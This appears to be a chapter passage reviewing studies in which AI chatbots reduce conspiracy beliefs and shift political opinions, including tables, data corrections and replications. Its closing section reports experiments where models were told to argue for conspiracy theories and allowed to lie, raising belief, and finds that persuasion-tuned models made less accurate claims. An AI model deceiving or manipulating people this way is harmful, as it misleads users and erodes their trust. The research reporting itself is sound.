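Velez and Liu's participants stated a position, and the language model argued against it without knowing why they held it. People can easily dismiss an argument that doesn't address their own reasons. Someone who thinks the moon landings were fake because the flag seemed to wave may not care how many people would have had to keep the secret, but might care that the flag had a rod along its top edge. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that many believers in conspiracy theories change their minds when a model answers the evidence they gave for their belief.

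### Three rounds with a chatbot

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that the sentence was true from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people whose answer described a conspiracy theory and who rated it at 50 or above.

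The researchers then randomly assigned some of these believers to discuss their theory with the model. They gave the model each believer's written reasons and rating, and instructed it to talk the person out of the belief. The others talked to the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better pets. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

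In the first experiment, run in January 2024, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the comparison group. About 27% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group. In the second experiment, which used a slightly newer version of the model, the difference was 12.3 points. Both versions are now several generations old.

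The effects of single fact-checks often fade within weeks, but belief in the theory had not detectably recovered when the researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months.

The effect was smaller among people who said the theory mattered more to their worldview. Among those who gave the highest importance rating, belief fell by 5.8 points, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 11.4. Belief fell by about 11 points even for theories about fraud in the 2020 election, and about 12 points for theories about COVID-19.

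A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims the model made in a set of example conversations covering the main topics, and rated 127 true and one misleading. Some participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control research. Their belief in it did not fall significantly, so the model was probably not just talking people out of whatever they had written, though such cases made up only 1.2% of the total.

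### A problem with the data

*Science* later published a warning about the article, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reports that the researchers had not applied their screening rules as described and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected files, which have 2,044 believers with complete ratings instead of 2,190 and still show an average fall in belief of about 20%. The more detailed figures above come from the original article and may change slightly.

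The replications are more reassuring than the correction. Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The original researchers have also reproduced it several times.

### Taking the dialogue apart

Unlike a newspaper correction, a conversation with a chatbot is long, polite and responsive to objections, and people may think a machine is impartial. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested which of these differences matter by removing them one at a time. Their first experiment used GPT-4 with 1,290 believers, and their second used the newer GPT-5.2 with 903.

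| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Original dialogue | 10.9 |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
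| Original dialogue | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Only the instruction to avoid evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Under that instruction, the model told stories, drew analogies, and asked people to think of those affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed facts, sources and counterarguments together, so the experiment can't show which of them people needed.

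The other differences may still matter somewhat. Each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least six or seven points, more than half of the original effect. If politeness accounted for three points, the researchers would probably have missed it.

They also asked people what had persuaded them, and most of those whose views had shifted mentioned facts and logic. These answers are weaker evidence than the table, because people may only have given a plausible reason, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did, and "the facts convinced me" is also a flattering one.

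The effect doesn't seem to depend on people believing that they are talking to a machine, either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people, and belief fell by a similar amount whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. In data pooled from three experiments, belief fell further among people who trusted AI more, but it still fell by about 11 points among those with fairly low trust.

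Every version was tailored. Even the single message responded to the theory and reasons that the person had written down, so these experiments can't show how much it matters to answer a believer's own reasons instead of giving the best general case against the theory. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes an analysis by Stasielowicz which suggests that examining the details of a particular theory, such as its dates and numbers, works better than trying to make people more sceptical in general. But a leaflet that isn't tailored to its reader could also examine those details.

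### Did writing out the evidence harden anyone?

Everyone in the 2024 experiments, including the comparison group, wrote out their evidence before giving a first rating, so the experiments can't show whether the writing made people more attached to the theory. A believer might have started at 70, argued themselves up to 85 while writing, and come down to 68 after the conversation, but the data would show only the fall from 85 to 68.

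One version of the study in *Just the Facts* partly tests whether writing out evidence hardens belief. In it, 137 people rated their belief before setting out their evidence in detail, and their average was 82.5. People who rated it afterwards averaged 80.5. If writing out evidence hardened belief, the second average should have been higher, and the margin of error makes a hardening of more than about one point unlikely. However, both groups had already briefly explained why they found the theory compelling, so the comparison tests only the effect of going into more detail.

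Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) studied reflection without counter-evidence in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*. For each participant, they picked a conspiracy theory that the person had just rated 6 to 10 out of 10. Some participants then listed their reasons for believing it, some listed their reservations, and some talked to a chatbot that asked about both but supplied no facts. Average belief fell in all three groups, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

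These falls are hard to interpret because there was no comparison group that skipped the reflection. The researchers had chosen theories that people had just rated highly, so some ratings would have fallen the second time anyway through regression to the mean. The most conspiracy-minded third of participants did not change significantly, and a few estimates for them pointed towards stronger belief. Listing one's reasons therefore doesn't seem to harden most believers' views, but we can't tell from this study whether it softens them, and there is some doubt about its effect on the most conspiracy-minded.

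### What the fall in belief says about motives

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it satisfies, such as wanting certainty or wanting to feel special. After three rounds of argument, participants' belief in their conspiracy theory fell on average and stayed lower, even though each round gave them a chance to defend it. Costello and colleagues conclude that this is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the motivated reasoning account, in which people reason mainly to protect such beliefs.

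The result is easier to reconcile with Kunda's version of motivated reasoning, in which people need a plausible case even for a conclusion they want to reach. Believers had written down their case, and the model rebutted it point by point. A person who wanted the theory to be true would then have had fewer reasons to believe it. On this reading, believers may still have wanted the theory to be true, but they needed reasons to believe it.

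Most people also kept the belief. In the second 2026 experiment the average rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9. If we treat these ratings as probabilities and suppose that everyone's changed in the same way, the odds in favour of the theory fell from about 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. Reading a study like the ones Ann and Bob read would shift the odds this much for someone who thought the study only one-third likely to be sound. The evidence against many of these theories is much stronger than that. Believers may have distrusted the chatbot, held other reasons that it never addressed, or resisted because they wanted the theory to be true, and we can't tell which from the average.

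Participants may also have had little at stake. Meyer and colleagues point out that someone who agrees with a conspiracy theory in a survey isn't necessarily heavily invested in it. Kahan's theory is about the risk of losing friends' trust, and participants' friends weren't watching the chat. The second 2026 experiment asked participants how many of the people close to them shared the theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points, compared with talking about something else. This suggests that a conversation can weaken someone's belief even when their friends share it, though the experiment can't show what happens when the person tells those friends about their doubts.

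People also became less confident in claims tied to their party. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. Conversations that answered each person's claim lowered their confidence in it more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Confidence fell most among the strongest deniers, although they also had the most room to fall. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report the same kind of effect on theories that have been part of anti-Jewish prejudice for centuries.

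### Talking and reading

The dialogue might work because a believer who types replies for eight minutes has to think about the arguments. According to the elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory of persuasion, people who think hard about a good argument are persuaded more and for longer. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024 they studied 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on what schools should teach about politically sensitive topics.

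GPT-4 tried to change each participant's view in one of four ways. Some people read a general message, and others read one tailored to their personal characteristics and politics. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued with them. The last group had a "motivational interview", a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for changing and, in this case, gave them no new arguments.

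Most of these approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the other side. The conversation did no better than the single general message, and the interview was often the weakest, with no clear effect on immigration views. Extra thinking therefore added little, and seems to have added least when people received no new information. In most versions, people who had moderated their views were no more willing to regard their opponents as reasonable.

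A much larger British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that conversation does help. Its 76,977 adult participants each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations with two of the models changed people's views 41% and 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model did.

The two results may not conflict. A gain of 41% on a three-point effect would be about 1.2 points, and Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences above roughly 1.5 points. The conversations in the British study averaged seven turns, so the models could make far more claims than would fit in a 200-word message. Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, checked that the core arguments were similar in all four versions. Conversation may therefore persuade mainly because it delivers more information,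 which would also explain why the single message in *Just the Facts* had about 79% of the dialogue's effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and their written explanation of it. Across this and other kinds of personalisation, the gain in persuasion was about 0.4 percentage points, less than one might expect from the conspiracy experiments. Participants could raise their own reasons during the conversation, so giving the models those reasons in advance may have added little. Reasons for believing a conspiracy theory may also vary more from person to person than reasons for supporting a tax.

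### Chatbots that argue for the middle

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) describes experiments that used a chatbot to move people on both sides of an issue towards the centre. In the first, 811 Americans rated their support for American aid to Ukraine from 1 to 7, where 4 meant keeping it at its current level. People who chose 4 could not take part. Participants could then talk for up to six minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which either gave fact-checked arguments for the middle option or made them feel that their own opinion was valid.

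People who talked to the first chatbot moved 0.39 points closer to the middle than the others, on a scale that ran three points either side of the middle. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15%. Walter could still detect the effect a month later in a survey disguised as an unrelated study. Liberals and conservatives moved about equally, though most people in both groups kept their original opinion.

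Walter had told the second chatbot to leave people more confident in their view. If its agreement had hardened opinions, that would explain some of the difference between the two groups, but the gap between liberals and conservatives did not change among people who used it. They enjoyed their conversation more and trusted the chatbot more than people who used the first one did. The first group's views did shift, and they reported learning more.

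The second experiment, on immigration, had three groups of about 280 people. One group talked to the chatbot, people in another each talked to a participant whom Walter had promised $1 for changing their mind, and the third read the arguments as plain text. All three groups ended closer to the middle on average, though the change after talking to a human could have been chance. The plain text moved people at least as far as the chatbot did. Walter included no untreated group and had again excluded everyone who started in the middle, so some of the movement is probably regression to the mean.

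Moving to the centre is also different from becoming more accurate, because a conspiracy theory is true or false, but nobody can look up the correct amount of aid to Ukraine. Walter chose the centre because it is a neutral reference point, and the same method would presumably move people towards another point if the instructions named one.

### The same openness to false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight persuasion strategies that they told models to use, such as telling stories or appealing to the other person's moral values. Telling models to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

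The researchers then used a model and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims from the conversations. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, and people did not reliably notice. They were responding to what looked like evidence, and few could have checked 25 claims in nine minutes. The lower accuracy doesn't show that falsehoods persuade better than truths, because the more persuasive models also made more claims, and a model instructed to keep producing facts may run short of true ones.

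In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The models raised belief substantially as well as lowering it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and afterwards trusted AI more, than people who heard the case against it.

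These participants had no settled view to defend, so the experiments can't show that a model could as easily talk a firm sceptic into a conspiracy theory. But they count against reading the 2024 results as evidence that people can tell a good argument from a bad one. Believers in the 2024 experiments moved towards the truth because the model gave them accurate information.

Debunking did have some advantages. Arguments against a theory produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguments for it. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Hearing the case against a theory also made the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards much more accurate, while hearing the case for it had little effect on the posts.
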